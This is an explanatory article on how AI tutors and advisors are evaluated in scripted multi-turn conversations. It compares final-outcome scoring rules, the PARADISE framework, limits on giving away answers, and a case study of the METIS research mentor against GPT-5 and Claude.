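# Multi-turn evaluation of AI tutors and advisors with scripted scenarios and final-outcome scores

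## What a scripted multi-turn evaluation consists of

AI tutors and advisors are assistants, now mostly running on large language models, that help a person learn something or work out what to do. Researchers test them in two main ways. In a single-turn rating, a judge scores one reply to an isolated prompt or picks the better of two replies. In a multi-turn evaluation, the assistant takes several turns in a conversation, later turns depend on earlier ones, and the judge scores how the conversation ended. The conversation follows a scenario, a written set-up that fixes who the student or client is, what that person wants and how the exchange opens. Conversations cost more to run and judge than single replies, which makes sense only if the final scores show differences between assistants that single-turn ratings miss. The final scores could also hide differences that are plain in a single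 reply.

### One request, judged twice

In an invented example, a 14-year-old named Hanna types, "Can you solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5? I got 9 but the book says 17." Assistant A replies with a full worked solution, correct at every step, while Assistant B asks what she wrote after removing the brackets.

A judge who sees only these two replies already has some basis for comparing them. A's algebra is right, its layout is clear, and it did what Hanna asked. B made no mistake but gave her very little. A judge with a background in teaching may still prefer B, guessing that the question will lead to something useful.

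Five replies later, the judge can see whether the tutoring worked. Hanna has thanked A, pasted in two more exercises and copied out both solutions. When she then tries a new equation alone, 4(x − 3) = 2x + 6, she repeats her original mistake by writing 4x − 3 on the left, and gets 4.5 instead of 9. With B, she answered that she had written 3x − 4. B's first reply didn't show whether the rest of the conversation would go well. B might use her answer to point out the 4 she forgot to multiply, or it might ignore her answer and give a stock explanation of linear equations. Once she writes that she has ten minutes left and just wants the solutions, B might hand them over, as A did from the start. It might even ask her for the book's answer, which she gave in her first message.

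Educators can see how a tutor adapts to a student when they have a whole conversation to judge. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, Google's LearnLM Team (2025) had teachers and other education experts play students in blind comparisons of five AI models. One mathematics specialist reported that the first tutor got a very unwilling student to do some work, while the second "simply gave the student the answers to the questions". A test can include an unwilling student only if it lets the student write back. Another participant was stunned when a tutor adjusted to a shortage of time. The team selected these remarks, and those in its main selection all favour Google's own model, so they illustrate what participants noticed but don't measure how often it happened.

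### The parts of the test

Every test of this kind needs a scenario with a persona, someone or something to play the student, a stopping rule, a judge, a rubric and a final score. The written material for Hanna could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Topic | Linear equations with brackets |
| Setting | Homework, alone, in the evening |
| Goal | Solve such equations without help in Friday's test |
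| Persona | Hanna, 14. Can collect terms and divide both sides. Multiplies only the first term in a bracket and is unaware of it. Writes short messages. |
| Constraints | Twenty minutes; knows no method beyond this chapter |
| Opening message | "Can you solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5? I got 9 but the book says 17." |
| Planned moves | If the assistant asks for her working, she gives 3x − 4. After the third reply she says she has ten minutes left and wants the answers. |
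| Instructions to the assistant | "You are a mathematics tutor for secondary school pupils." |
| Stopping rule | Five replies, or earlier if Hanna leaves |
| End task | 4(x − 3) = 2x + 6, without help |
| Rubric | 0 = repeats the slip; 1 = correct answer, cannot explain it; 2 = correct answer and explains the step |

Real scenarios have much the same fields. The LearnLM Team drew on teachers and partner organisations for its scenario bank. Its scenarios contain a topic, a learning goal, a first message, a persona, a setting, a plan of suggested actions, any material the student needs, and instructions for the model. In *METIS*, Kumar, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested an AI research mentor for undergraduates with simpler scenarios containing a topic, a persona, constraints, and a template for the opening question about getting started in research.

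The most important part of the persona is what the student does not know. If the persona lists only Hanna's age and mood, whoever plays her can understand everything at the first explanation, and every tutor will look good. An error that follows a rule, like her treatment of brackets, gives the tutor something to find. Constraints make advice that would suit most people bad for this person, so they reveal when an assistant is giving a standard answer. For a would-be researcher, the constraints might be the hours free each week and the computing power available.

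Every assistant receives the same opening message, word for word. The first exchange is therefore a single-turn test. A researcher can rate the first reply alone, let the conversation continue, and compare that rating with the final-outcome score for the same conversation.

Planned moves put pressure on the assistant at a known moment. Without them, one player may push for the answer at once and another not at all, and the resulting difference in scores would look like a difference between the assistants. For the same reason, every assistant has to receive identical instructions.

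A role-player (a person) or a simulated student (a language model instructed to act as the learner) then plays Hanna. The rule for ending the conversation affects the result. A fixed number of replies gives every assistant equal opportunity to help, but forces the conversation to continue after the student has what she came for. Ending when the student is satisfied is more natural, but an assistant that hands over answers will satisfy her early.

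The judge may be a person or a model judge, meaning a language model that scores against written criteria. Those criteria and their scale are the rubric. The LearnLM Team separated playing the student from judging the tutor, because the effort of being a convincing student can conflict with assessing the teaching. After one conversation an educator wrote, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but went on to condemn the same conversation as tutoring. Kumar and colleagues gave their model judges the student's persona and the conversation so far, and told them to score each reply as that student would. The final score is a single number for the end state, such as the rating of the last reply or Hanna's mark on the end task.

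### Four degrees of scripting

The designer's main choice is how much of the student's side to write in advance. At one extreme, the designer writes all of it, and the tutor's side as well. The assistant receives a finished transcript, say Hanna's exchange with some tutor up to her third message, and adds one reply. Everything before that reply is identical for all assistants, so any difference in the scores comes from the replies or the judging. But the assistant has to continue a conversation it might never have produced. B, for example, would have to follow two turns of lecturing that were not its own. The test also ends with the reply, so a brilliant question has no more effect on the conversation than a pointless one. This format falls between single-turn rating and full multi-turn evaluation, because the assistant has to take a history into account but replies only once.

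A designer can also write just the student's messages and send them one after another, whatever the assistant replies. MT-Bench, a widely used test of general chatbots, consists of 80 two-turn dialogues in this format, across subjects from writing to mathematics. The student's words stay constant, and the assistant's earlier replies are part of the conversation, so a judge can check whether it contradicts itself or loses track of what it was told. But the student's next message may not fit the assistant's reply. Suppose Hanna's second message is "I wrote 3x − 4, is that right?" This is a natural answer to B's question, but after A's worked solution, which has the correct expansion in its first line, it reads as if she had not looked. Designers can avoid the mismatch with messages vague enough to follow anything ("Can you explain that again?"), but these do little to test a tutor. *Beyond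 Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, classes the MT-Bench family as static because the assistant's replies have no influence on what comes next.

On Chatbot Arena, a public platform where users compare two models side by side, the user reads the replies and then writes the next message, which goes to both models. The LearnLM Team objects that this does not show where each model would have taken the student by itself. This is a serious limitation for evaluating tutors, because most of a tutor's job is leading the student.

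With a simulated student, the designer fixes the scenario, the opening message, the model that plays Hanna and its instructions, but not the wording of her later messages, which depend on what the assistant wrote. She supplies her working if B asks for it, and pastes in the next exercise if A solves everything. The same scenario can be run many times at low cost. However, Hanna herself becomes less realistic, because a language model that can solve the equation must act as though it can't, even while a tutor explains the point to it.

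A human role-player with a plan can judge when a teenager would get bored or pretend to have understood. The scenario and the plan stay constant, and the same person can play the same student against two assistants in turn, as the educators in the LearnLM Team's study did. This removes differences between players from the comparison, but it also lets the first conversation influence the second. One educator in that study realised how intimidating the first tutor had been only after meeting the other one. An adult who plays Hanna already knows the algebra, so she can't learn it from either tutor. The team also names the expense of expert participants as a main limitation of its method.

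Fixed messages remove much of the random variation from the scores, but they don't necessarily make a test more sensitive, meaning more reliable at detecting a real difference between two assistants. If the assistants differ mainly in how they influence what a student says next, fixed messages remove that difference too.

### Why the conversations part ways

Li and colleagues put the distinction between static and interactive tests in symbols. Let hₜ be the conversation up to and including the student's message at turn t, rₜ the assistant's reply, and qₜ₊₁ the student's next message. In a static test the designer has settled qₜ₊₁ beforehand. In an interactive test,

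qₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | hₜ, rₜ),

which means that the next message is a draw from a range of possible messages, and that both the history and the latest reply affect how likely each one is.

In Hanna's case, both assistants have the same history at turn 1, her opening message. Their replies differ, so her second messages come from different distributions. At turn 2 the histories differ in both the reply and her reaction to it, and each assistant answers a message that the other never received. From then on, the two conversations may share only the opening message. Even if Hanna could react in only three ways each time (show her working, demand the answer, or say "ok"), a conversation with five replies and four reactions between them could take 3⁴ = 81 paths.

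Because the next message is randomly sampled, the same assistant can also have two different conversations from the same scenario. With only one conversation per assistant, designers cannot tell whether a tutor scored higher because it is better or by chance, so they need repeated runs, many scenarios, or both.

Comparing the assistants turn by turn also stops making sense. B's fourth reply may deal with the bracket error while A's fourth reply solves exercise three. B then has the harder task because its first question revealed the error. A judge comparing the two replies might well mark B down for the confusion that its good question uncovered. Comparing the assistants at the end of the conversation is fairer, since both started with the same student and the same goal.

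### Standardised patients and virtual students

Medical schools faced the conflict between control and realism long before chatbot evaluators did. Testing doctors on real patients is realistic, but the difficulty varies from patient to patient. *The use of standardized patients for mock oral board exams in neurology* (2006) describes an American specialist examination in which candidates had thirty minutes to question and examine a live patient with a neurological disorder. Some patients openly revealed their diagnosis, and some had a diagnosis that was easier to spot, so two equally good candidates could face quite different tests.

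The American neurologist Howard Barrows had developed an alternative in the 1960s, the "programmed patient": a healthy person whom he coached to present the symptoms of a real case. Accounts of his motive differ. *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* (2023) dates the idea to 1963 and traces it to students who wanted practice before they met live patients. A German position paper, *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients* (2019), says Barrows used the method to examine students on typical neurological syndromes. *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training* gives the second account some support, since it credits the first known effective use to Barrows and his colleague Stephen Abrahamson, who appraised students' performance in neurological examinations. According to the German paper, "simulated patient" is the usual term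 in teaching, and "standardised patient" is the term for highly standardised examinations. An educator who plays Hanna from a scenario does the work of a standardised patient, but the candidate being examined is a chatbot.

Software has played the student since at least AutoTutor, a program that held typed conversations with college students about computer literacy. In *Simulating Human Tutor Dialog Moves in AutoTutor* (2001), the psychologists Person, Graesser and colleagues assessed it in sessions with virtual students of varying ability. After three cycles of evaluation, they concluded that it could produce effective teaching moves resembling those of human tutors and was a "reasonably effective conversational partner". Virtual students let developers test a tutor with weak and able learners on demand, and test each revised version in comparable sessions.

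Real students exposed a different kind of fault. *Dialog Move Generation and Conversation Management in AutoTutor* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 2000) includes excerpts from some of the program's first sessions with them. In one, AutoTutor remarked that a computer also has a monitor, and the student asked the lab assistant whether to answer yes or no before typing "yes". In another, a student twice typed "i don't know" and told the lab assistant that the exchange was really confusing. Students could not tell whether the program was waiting for them to reply. A judge reading AutoTutor's sentences one at a time would have found little wrong with them, and a virtual student that sends a message whenever the tutor stops would not have shown this confusion. The developers responded with a network of 78 dialogue pathways, many of which included phrases such as "Moving on" to signal that AutoTutor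 would keep talking. They report that this cleared up most of the confusion.

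## How the final score is defined

Evaluators can reduce a conversation to one final score in several ways, so two evaluators who agree on the quality of every reply can still disagree about which assistant did better.

Suppose Hanna's homework conversation has four assistant replies, and a judge rates each one from 0 to 2 for how much it helps her. Assistant A solves her exercises and gets 1.7, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5, with the ratings falling slightly as she keeps copying. Assistant B starts with a question and gets 0.9, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. A rating of 1.6 or more counts as success. Let sₜ be the rating of the reply at turn t, and n the number of replies, which is four here.

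| Measure | Formula | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply (a single-turn rating) | s₁ | 1.7 | 0.9 | A |
| Mean over turns | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 1.625 | 1.4 | A |
| Turns to success | smallest t with sₜ ≥ 1.6 | 1 | 3 | A |
| Last-turn score | sₙ | 1.5 | 1.8 | B |
| Peak | largest sₜ | 1.7 | 1.8 | B |
| Change | sₙ − s₁ | −0.2 | +0.9 | B |

A leads on both the single-turn rating and the mean, so a researcher who reported the mean would conclude that the single-turn rating favored the better assistant. With the last-turn score from the same rated conversations, the researcher would conclude that it favored the wrong one. Whether researchers learn anything new from multi-turn evaluation therefore depends partly on which final score they choose.

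### What the turn scores reward

The last-turn score rates an assistant by where the student stands when the conversation stops. Kumar and colleagues use it for their research mentor and base each rating on a weighted rubric. A weakness of the score is that it depends on the stopping rule. A leads by 1.7 to 1.3 after two replies, they are level at 1.6 after three, and B leads only after the fourth. If Hanna leaves as soon as a reply reaches 1.6, A finishes at turn 1 with 1.7 and B at turn 3 with 1.6, so A wins on the last-turn score as well. The last reply's rating may also have little to do with the teaching, for example if the reply is "You're welcome, good luck on Friday".

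The mean gives every reply the same weight, so it favours an assistant that is useful from the start over one that first spends a turn or two finding out what the student has misunderstood. The mean also depends on the length of the conversation. If A kept scoring 1.5 per reply and B 1.8, their means would be equal after seven replies, at about 1.57, and B's would be higher from the eighth. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for scoring dialogues automatically, requires that length alone not raise or lower a conversation's summary score. A plain mean can fail that requirement when the extra turns are easy.

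If the final score is the peak rating, one excellent reply is enough for a high score, whatever happens afterwards. The peak can't fall with further turns, so assistants that prolong the conversation get more chances to raise their score. The peak also tends to be too high, because the highest of ten slightly unreliable ratings is likely to be one where the judge was too generous.

Scoring the change from first to last turn rewards a bad start. An assistant rated 1.8 on all four replies would score 0 and lose to B, although B never did better at any turn. A, which started at 1.7, could have gained at most 0.3. The change also measures the replies, not the student, so it is different from learning gain, which compares two tests of what the student can do.

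Turns to success rewards speed, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.9, both assistants succeed immediately. At 1.8, B succeeds at turn 4 and A never does, which reverses the result at 1.6. The researcher also needs a rule for conversations that never reach the threshold, because leaving them out makes an assistant that succeeds either quickly or not at all look better than it is. The measure also ignores what happens after the threshold is reached, such as A's drop back below 1.6 at turn 4. When most assistants succeed at the first reply, the count barely distinguishes them. Kumar and colleagues set their threshold of 1.6 after the fact, and the averages in their test ranged only from 1.0 to 1.4 turns. METIS took more turns than GPT-5 but had a slightly higher last-turn score.

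Some benchmarks use the lowest rating, which gives A 1.5 and B 0.9. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs several multi-turn benchmarks under common rules, takes the minimum across turns by default so that one failure lowers the score for the whole dialogue. On Multi-IF, a test of whether models keep following instructions over several turns, GPT-5.4 scored 55.44% when the toolkit took the lowest value both within and across turns, and 100% when it took the highest. GLM-5 scored 7.13% and 95.05% under the same two settings. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same, with some local changes.

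That is only partly reassuring, because the toolkit has no simulated users yet, and fixed user messages give a slow start like B's little chance to lead to a better outcome. Reversals like the one in the table may be more common when the student can respond.

### Scores for the conversation as a whole

A judge can also read the whole transcript and give it a single rating. In the notation used earlier, this is J(hₙ, rₙ), a judgement of the history up to the student's last message plus the last reply. This can catch faults that rating a reply in isolation would miss. *SKG-Eval* lists failures in which each reply looks acceptable but the sequence does not, such as when an assistant contradicts what it said two turns before. The drawback is that the judge weights the turns without stating how. One reader of Hanna's conversation with B may forgive the slow start and another may not, and we can't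 tell from the rating alone which of them gave it.

A rubric can make some of that weighting explicit. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, uses a model judge to rate five aspects of a dialogue separately. Correctness of the final answer counts for 30% of the quality score, consistency, relevance and efficiency for 20% each, and adaptability for 10%. The benchmark separately records a yes-or-no judgement of whether the user's need was fully resolved, so an assistant can be pleasant and efficient to deal with and still fail.

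A score based on the student's test result measures the learner rather than the tutor's replies. It is either the result after the conversation, y₁, or the learning gain y₁ − y₀, where y₀ is the result before it. *EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) calculates the gain this way from a simulated student's accuracy. Subtracting y₀ matters because otherwise a student who could already solve the equations would make any tutor look successful. Either score can still mislead if the test repeats the exercises from the conversation and Hanna still has the transcript on her screen. She might get nine out of ten right after A's worked solutions and six out of ten after B's questions. With new equations and no transcript, A's advantage could vanish.

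For an advisor, the natural equivalent is a checkable end state. The researcher writes down beforehand what has to be true at the end and scores E = 1 if it is true and E = 0 if not. "The assistant names the correct diagnosis" is easy to check, but "the student has a usable plan" first has to be broken into requirements, such as a first step she can take this week, a workload that fits her free hours and data she can get. The score can then be the share of those requirements that the plan meets, which separates a plan with one gap from a useless one. Scoring the end state allows the assistant to reach it in any way, but it also gives full marks for a lucky guess, or for a correct diagnosis that follows three wrong ones that frightened the patient.

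### PARADISE: success minus cost

Long before language models, researchers at AT&T Labs tried to put the result of a conversation and the trouble of getting there into one formula. The framework that Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed was for spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetable services. It defines performance as

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ).

Here κ measures success at the task, each cᵢ is a cost such as the number of utterances, and α and the wᵢ are weights. N subtracts each quantity's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts quantities as different as a success rate and a count of utterances on a common scale.

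Success is a checkable end state. For a train enquiry, the key lists the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. The evaluator compares the key with what the user and the system actually conveyed to each other, and calculates

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the observed share of matches and P(E) the share that chance alone would produce. A κ of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Correcting for chance lets the evaluator compare systems that do tasks of different difficulty.

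The weights come from users. After their conversations, people rate how satisfied they were, and a linear regression estimates how strongly success and each cost predict those ratings. Walker and colleagues demonstrate this on invented data for two timetable systems. One stops to confirm each detail with a yes-or-no question. The other carries on and leaves the caller to correct it. The confirming system succeeds more often (κ of 0.777 against 0.555), but in a sample of eight users each its conversations take an average of 49.5 utterances against 27.8, and 27 of those go on repairing misunderstandings, against about 10. The regression gives

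Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs).

The formula leaves out the number of utterances because that number rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. The confirming system averages −0.44 and the other system 0.44. The system that failed more often therefore scores higher, although with only 16 users the difference is no more than a trend (p < 0.07).

*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field, describes PARADISE as still widely used as a baseline. Its creators warned against applying the weights to other systems or tasks. They also pointed out that κ treats all correct answers as equally good, so a slow local train counts as much as an express.

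A more serious difficulty is that satisfaction is a less reliable measure for tutoring than for a timetable service, where callers know whether they got their train. A student who wants her homework finished may be delighted with an assistant that taught her nothing, and weights fitted to her ratings would build that preference into the score. PARADISE would also count the turns in which B and Hanna sort out her bracket error as repairs, and therefore as a cost, although they are the most valuable part of the lesson. For a tutor, it would be better to fit the weights to a later test than to satisfaction, and to consider carefully which turns to count as costs.

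### Outcomes or every turn?

The main argument for scoring outcomes is that good teaching often looks unhelpful at first. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) note in *The Assistance Dilemma* that training on single replies penalises a question whose value becomes clear only several turns later. Adding up ratings of single replies biases a multi-turn test in the same way, which is why the opening question lowers B's mean.

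Reliable turn ratings can also be hard to collect. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis, mostly in conversations with three fixed user messages. Three clinicians rated individual assistant turns for safety and for whether they would be fit to send. Their agreement on safety was barely above chance (κ of about 0.03), compared with 0.64 on the final replies in the same conversations, so the researchers dropped the turn ratings. This doesn't show that judges can't score turns, because the clinicians checked final replies against specific criteria, such as whether the reply named a crisis service, but answered a general question about safety for individual turns. The vagueness of that question may explain as much of the disagreement as the difficulty of rating individual turns.

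A final outcome can hide how the assistant reached it. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tutor who brings a student to the right answer but reveals the solution too early. It also criticizes Success@k and Telling@k, two measures built around the final answer, for missing steps that the tutor reveals too early.

DistressBench's judges see the whole conversation but score only the final reply. The rationale is that something the model said earlier and then abandoned doesn't help the user. The same rule applies to harm, so a model can make a dangerous suggestion in its first reply and still pass the criterion on harmful content if its final reply contains none. This is hard to defend, because the user may have acted on the suggestion before the third reply.

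The choice is less clear for helpful content. Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed an action that the clinicians wanted. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, the model had offered a route to human help earlier but left it out of the final reply. A strict judge would mark this as a failure because somebody in distress should not have to scroll up for help, but the phone number is still in the conversation, and a model that gave it once has done more than one that never did.

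The team also tried giving credit for a criterion met at any turn. On 41 multi-turn conversations, this changed 202 of 1,500 verdicts, 193 of them from "not met" to "met". Some models gained more than others, so the choice of rule affects comparisons between models as well as overall scores. Final-turn scoring agreed much better with the clinicians (κ of 0.810 against 0.612), but the clinicians were told to grade the final turn, and Rein and colleagues accept that the comparison can't show which rule is right.

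Their alternative had one sensible feature, which was to treat benefit and harm differently. A helpful element counted if it appeared in any turn, but the harm criterion required every turn to be free of harm. Late help can still be useful, whereas a good later reply doesn't necessarily undo early harm. This suggests rating helpfulness by the outcome and safety by the minimum across turns. Using the minimum for helpfulness would penalize B for opening with a question.

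### An outcome with a limit on giving away answers

In tutoring, a tutor doing the student's work is the harm that an outcome score is most likely to miss. Two related studies built a limit on this into their scores. They used the scores as training rewards, which a tutor model learns to make as high as it can. This tests a definition severely, because the model's behaviour tends to reveal any loophole.

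Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, subtract a penalty from the simulated student's success rate:

F = y₁ − λ(1 − p).

Here y₁ is the share of attempts in which the student solves the problem after the conversation. The value of p is 1 if every model judge accepts the tutoring and 0 if any rejects it, whether for giving the answer away or for being unhelpful. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0, the trained tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points and gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With λ = 1.5, it raised the success rate by 21.2 points and gave away the solution in 5.4% of conversations.

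Models without this training differed just as sharply. DeepSeek V3 raised the success rate by 39.3 points and gave away 46.6% of solutions, while Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash raised it by 4.3 points and gave away 0.9%. Ranking the two by outcomes alone would put DeepSeek V3 far ahead and hide how often it gave away solutions.

With a subtracted penalty, the evaluator still has to choose λ, and that choice can determine the winner. When Hanna took the test with the transcript on her screen, she scored 0.9 after A and 0.6 after B. If the judges reject A and accept B, A's score falls to 0.7 at λ = 0.2, which still beats B's 0.6, but at λ = 0.5 it falls to 0.4 and A loses. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which any rejection replaces the whole score with −λ, so no amount of student success can make up for giving away the answer.

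Macina and colleagues changed the test as well as the penalty. The student has to solve a new variant of the problem and can see its own earlier messages but none of the tutor's. If the student improves, the score starts from the normalised gain,

g = (y₁ − y₀) / (1 − y₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. Going from 0.2 to 0.6 and going from 0.8 to 0.9 both give 0.5. The gain counts only if a model judge finds that everything the tutor stated was correct and that the tutor did not hand over the solution, either outright or by leaving only a trivial step. A conversation that fails either condition gets a fixed penalty. If it passes both, the score is g multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the tutor gets more long-winded.

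The conditions were still needed with the new test. A tutor trained without them gave away the solution in 61% of conversations and achieved the same gain as one trained with them. Giving away the solution no longer helped the student on the test, but it didn't lower the tutor's score either, so training didn't remove the habit. Even a careful test on unseen problems can therefore give the same score to a tutor that teaches and one that gives away solutions.

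A combined rule like this settles part of the dispute, because B can ask an unhelpful-looking question without losing marks and A can't win by doing Hanna's homework. But it covers only the faults on its list, so a tutor who is correct and doesn't give away the answer would pass even if they intimidated the student. It also counts handing over the answer as a failure. That is usually right for a tutor, but a client who asks an advisor about a filing deadline needs the date, and a person in crisis needs the phone number. A limit for advisors would have to cover other faults, such as false claims or advice that ignores the client's constraints.

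A score from a single conversation also cannot reward good teaching whose benefits come after the conversation ends. One example is gradually withdrawing support, such as by setting the student work to do alone. The tutor built by Macina and colleagues stopped doing this during training.

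## A research advisor tested in both formats: the METIS study

Kumar and colleagues compared their AI research mentor, METIS, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on single prompts and in short conversations, using model judges for both. On single prompts, the judges clearly preferred METIS to Claude but only slightly preferred it to GPT-5. In conversations, METIS tied with Claude and finished slightly ahead of GPT-5, a lead the researchers report as statistically significant. If both results hold, each format detects a difference that the other misses. However, the conversation result comes from five scenarios, and the two tests differed in much more than the number of turns.

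### The mentor, its rivals and the judges

Kumar and colleagues built METIS to guide undergraduates from a first idea to a conference paper. Lossfunk, the Bangalore AI lab where they work, lists the study as a workshop paper at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference. METIS combines a language model with detailed instructions and a memory of earlier turns. It also has tools to search the literature and attached documents, check methodology and consult a collection of research advice. GPT-5 and Claude could also search the web and attached documents, but didn't have the advice collection.

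The 90 single prompts cover six stages of a project, with 15 prompts each: before the student has an idea (A), the idea (B), the research plan (C), the first draft (D), the second draft (E) and the final version (F). A typical stage-A student wants to do AI research but doesn't know where to start. A stage-C student asks for a six-month plan for work on compressible language models with little computing power. Every prompt has a persona and constraints. For the last three stages, the researchers also attached published papers, cut to fit the stage, so the stage-E paper lacks its experiments. They wrote all the prompts themselves and based them on the same six stages that METIS has instructions for, which may favour their system.

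The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2-exp and Grok 4 Fast. None is from OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither rival could benefit from a judge favoring its own model family. For the single prompts, the judges acted as expert evaluators, comparing two replies on seven aspects, such as critique of the methodology, guidance on the literature and completeness of the plan, and naming a winner or a tie. They also acted as the student for these prompts, scoring one reply on a rubric. The conversation results come only from the student rubric.

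### One score, worked out

The student rubric has four parts, each scored from 0 to 2. Actionability (a) is how concrete the next steps are, clarity (c) is how clearly the reply explains them, constraint-fit (f) is how well the advice respects the student's time, computing power and skills, and confidence-gain (g) is how much the reply reduces her uncertainty. The overall score is

S = 0.35a + 0.25c + 0.25f + 0.15g.

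The researchers set the weights in advance, after pilot conversations. They gave actionability the most weight because they consider concrete next steps most important for a learner's progress.

Suppose a student has six hours a week and only a laptop, and an advisor suggests that she reproduce one result from a named paper, starting from its published code. The steps are concrete (a = 1.8) and easy to follow (c = 1.6), and she feels less lost (g = 1.4), but the training run is too heavy for her laptop (f = 1.2). The score is 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.30 = 1.54. The researchers say a conversation succeeds at the first turn that scores at least 1.6, so this reply would fall just short. If the advisor then suggests a smaller model and f rises to 1.5, the score becomes 1.615 and the conversation succeeds at turn 2. The final score is the score of the last reply.

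On paper, a score of 1.6 is hard to reach. The judge has to cap the relevant score at 0.8 if a step could apply to any student, and can give 1.0 or more only by pointing to the student's particular constraints. The judge also has to consider whether the reply would help the student act within one to three days, and METIS is instructed to include actions for that period in its detailed replies. This overlap may reflect the researchers' view of good mentoring, and if they are right, the advantage it gives METIS is deserved. But Kumar and colleagues describe no such instruction for GPT-5 and Claude, so apparently only METIS's instructions covered this criterion.

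### The results side by side

| Test | METIS against GPT-5 | METIS against Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts: comparisons won by METIS, without ties | 54% | 71% |
| Single prompts: student rubric | METIS higher | METIS higher |
| Conversations: final score | METIS higher by 0.088 (p = 0.043) | Comparable (p = 0.289) |
| Conversations: mean turns to success | 1.4 against 1.0 | 1.4 against 1.2 |

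The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two advisors were equally good. At the usual threshold of 0.05, METIS's difference from Claude is statistically significant on single prompts, as is its difference from GPT-5 in conversations.

A lead of 0.088 is small on a scale from 0 to 2. METIS would have the same lead if it scored a quarter of a point higher than GPT-5 on actionability and the same on everything else.

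The win rates come from at most 90 prompts per rival, and another 90 prompts would have given somewhat different rates. Kumar and colleagues express this uncertainty with Wilson intervals. For a win rate p̂ from n comparisons, the 95% interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With n = 90, the interval for 71% runs from about 61% to 79%, so the judges' preference for METIS over Claude is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for 54% runs from about 44% to 64%. It includes 50%, so the result is compatible with no difference between METIS and GPT-5, but also with METIS winning nearly two comparisons in three.

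Other ways of counting don't change this. Up to 8% of the comparisons are ties, and leaving out that many widens the interval slightly, to between 43% and 64%. Counting each judge's vote separately would give 270 votes and an interval from 48% to 60%, which still includes 50% even though it treats three votes on the same two replies as independent. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54% would require about 1,200 prompts.

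The results for single stages are even less certain. With 15 prompts, 11 wins and 4 losses would still give an interval for the win rate of 48% to 89%. Kumar and colleagues report that METIS had a modest advantage in stages A and B and its largest in stages D to F. This pattern is more credible than the result for any one stage, because the advantage in the later stages has a plausible common cause: the expert judges' criteria reward what METIS is instructed to do when a student attaches a paper. It must base its answer on the paper, cite the page and, for questions about experiments or methods, propose at least three experiments whose results could prove the hypothesis wrong.

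The advice collection, the one tool the rivals lacked, explains less of METIS's advantage. Among the comparisons with surviving logs, METIS beat GPT-5 in 7 of 15 when it had used the collection and in 40 of 66 when it had not. It beat Claude in 9 of 15 and 49 of 67, respectively. The researchers suspect that METIS used the collection mainly for vague, early-stage prompts, which are harder, but 15 cases are too few to support a firmer conclusion. Oddly, METIS used the collection in fewer than a fifth of these comparisons, although its instructions describe the collection as the primary tool for most queries.

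### What the conversations tested

GPT-5's mean of 1.0 turns to success means that its first reply reached the 1.6 threshold in all five scenarios. Claude's mean of 1.2 comes to six turns in total, so it needed a second turn in one scenario. METIS came last with seven turns, which means it needed either two turns in two scenarios or three turns in one. If every conversation reached the threshold, at least 12 of the 15 did so on the first reply. Turns to success was therefore close to a single-turn rating.

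METIS nevertheless finished ahead of GPT-5, and its instructions may explain why. They require its first substantive reply to ask about the student's computing power, weekly hours, current projects, access to a mentor, deadlines and biggest obstacle. These questions take up space and don't tell her what to do next, so they could easily lower the reply's actionability score. If METIS then used her answers, its later replies would fit her better than advice written without them. Hanna's assistant B started low and finished high for the same reason.

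We can't tell from the paper whether this happened, because Kumar and colleagues leave the full protocol to supplementary material and don't explain in the text who or what wrote the student's later messages. If they fixed the messages in advance, the student could have answered METIS's questions only by luck, and we could learn little about those questions from METIS's higher final score. If a language model wrote the messages, the questions might have raised the score, but the result would depend on how readily that model supplied the missing details.

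The subject matter also changed between the formats. The scenarios feature different students, including a volunteer in civic technology, a healthcare AI student with limited computing power and a privacy-conscious safety researcher, but every conversation opens with a templated question about getting started in research, which belongs to stage A. METIS's single-turn advantage was largest in the later stages, where the student has a paper to attach. Claude may have matched METIS in the conversations simply because they left those stages out, and five single prompts about getting started might have produced the same result. Comparing the scores of the first and last replies in these conversations would settle this.

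Finally, the way of scoring changed. The 54% and 71% are preferences between two replies, whereas the final scores are marks for one reply at a time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that preferences tend to separate systems better, using model judges on general chatbot questions. He calculated how reliably a single judge could compare systems given unlimited questions, where 1 is perfect. Reliability could reach at most 0.986 for preferences, based on a small experiment with 11 systems, and between 0.80 and 0.93 for marks from current judges on a generic rubric. METIS's clear win over Claude therefore came from the measure that is better at finding differences. But METIS also scored higher than both rivals when single prompts were marked with the student rubric, so the change of measure can't fully explain Claude's better showing in conversation.

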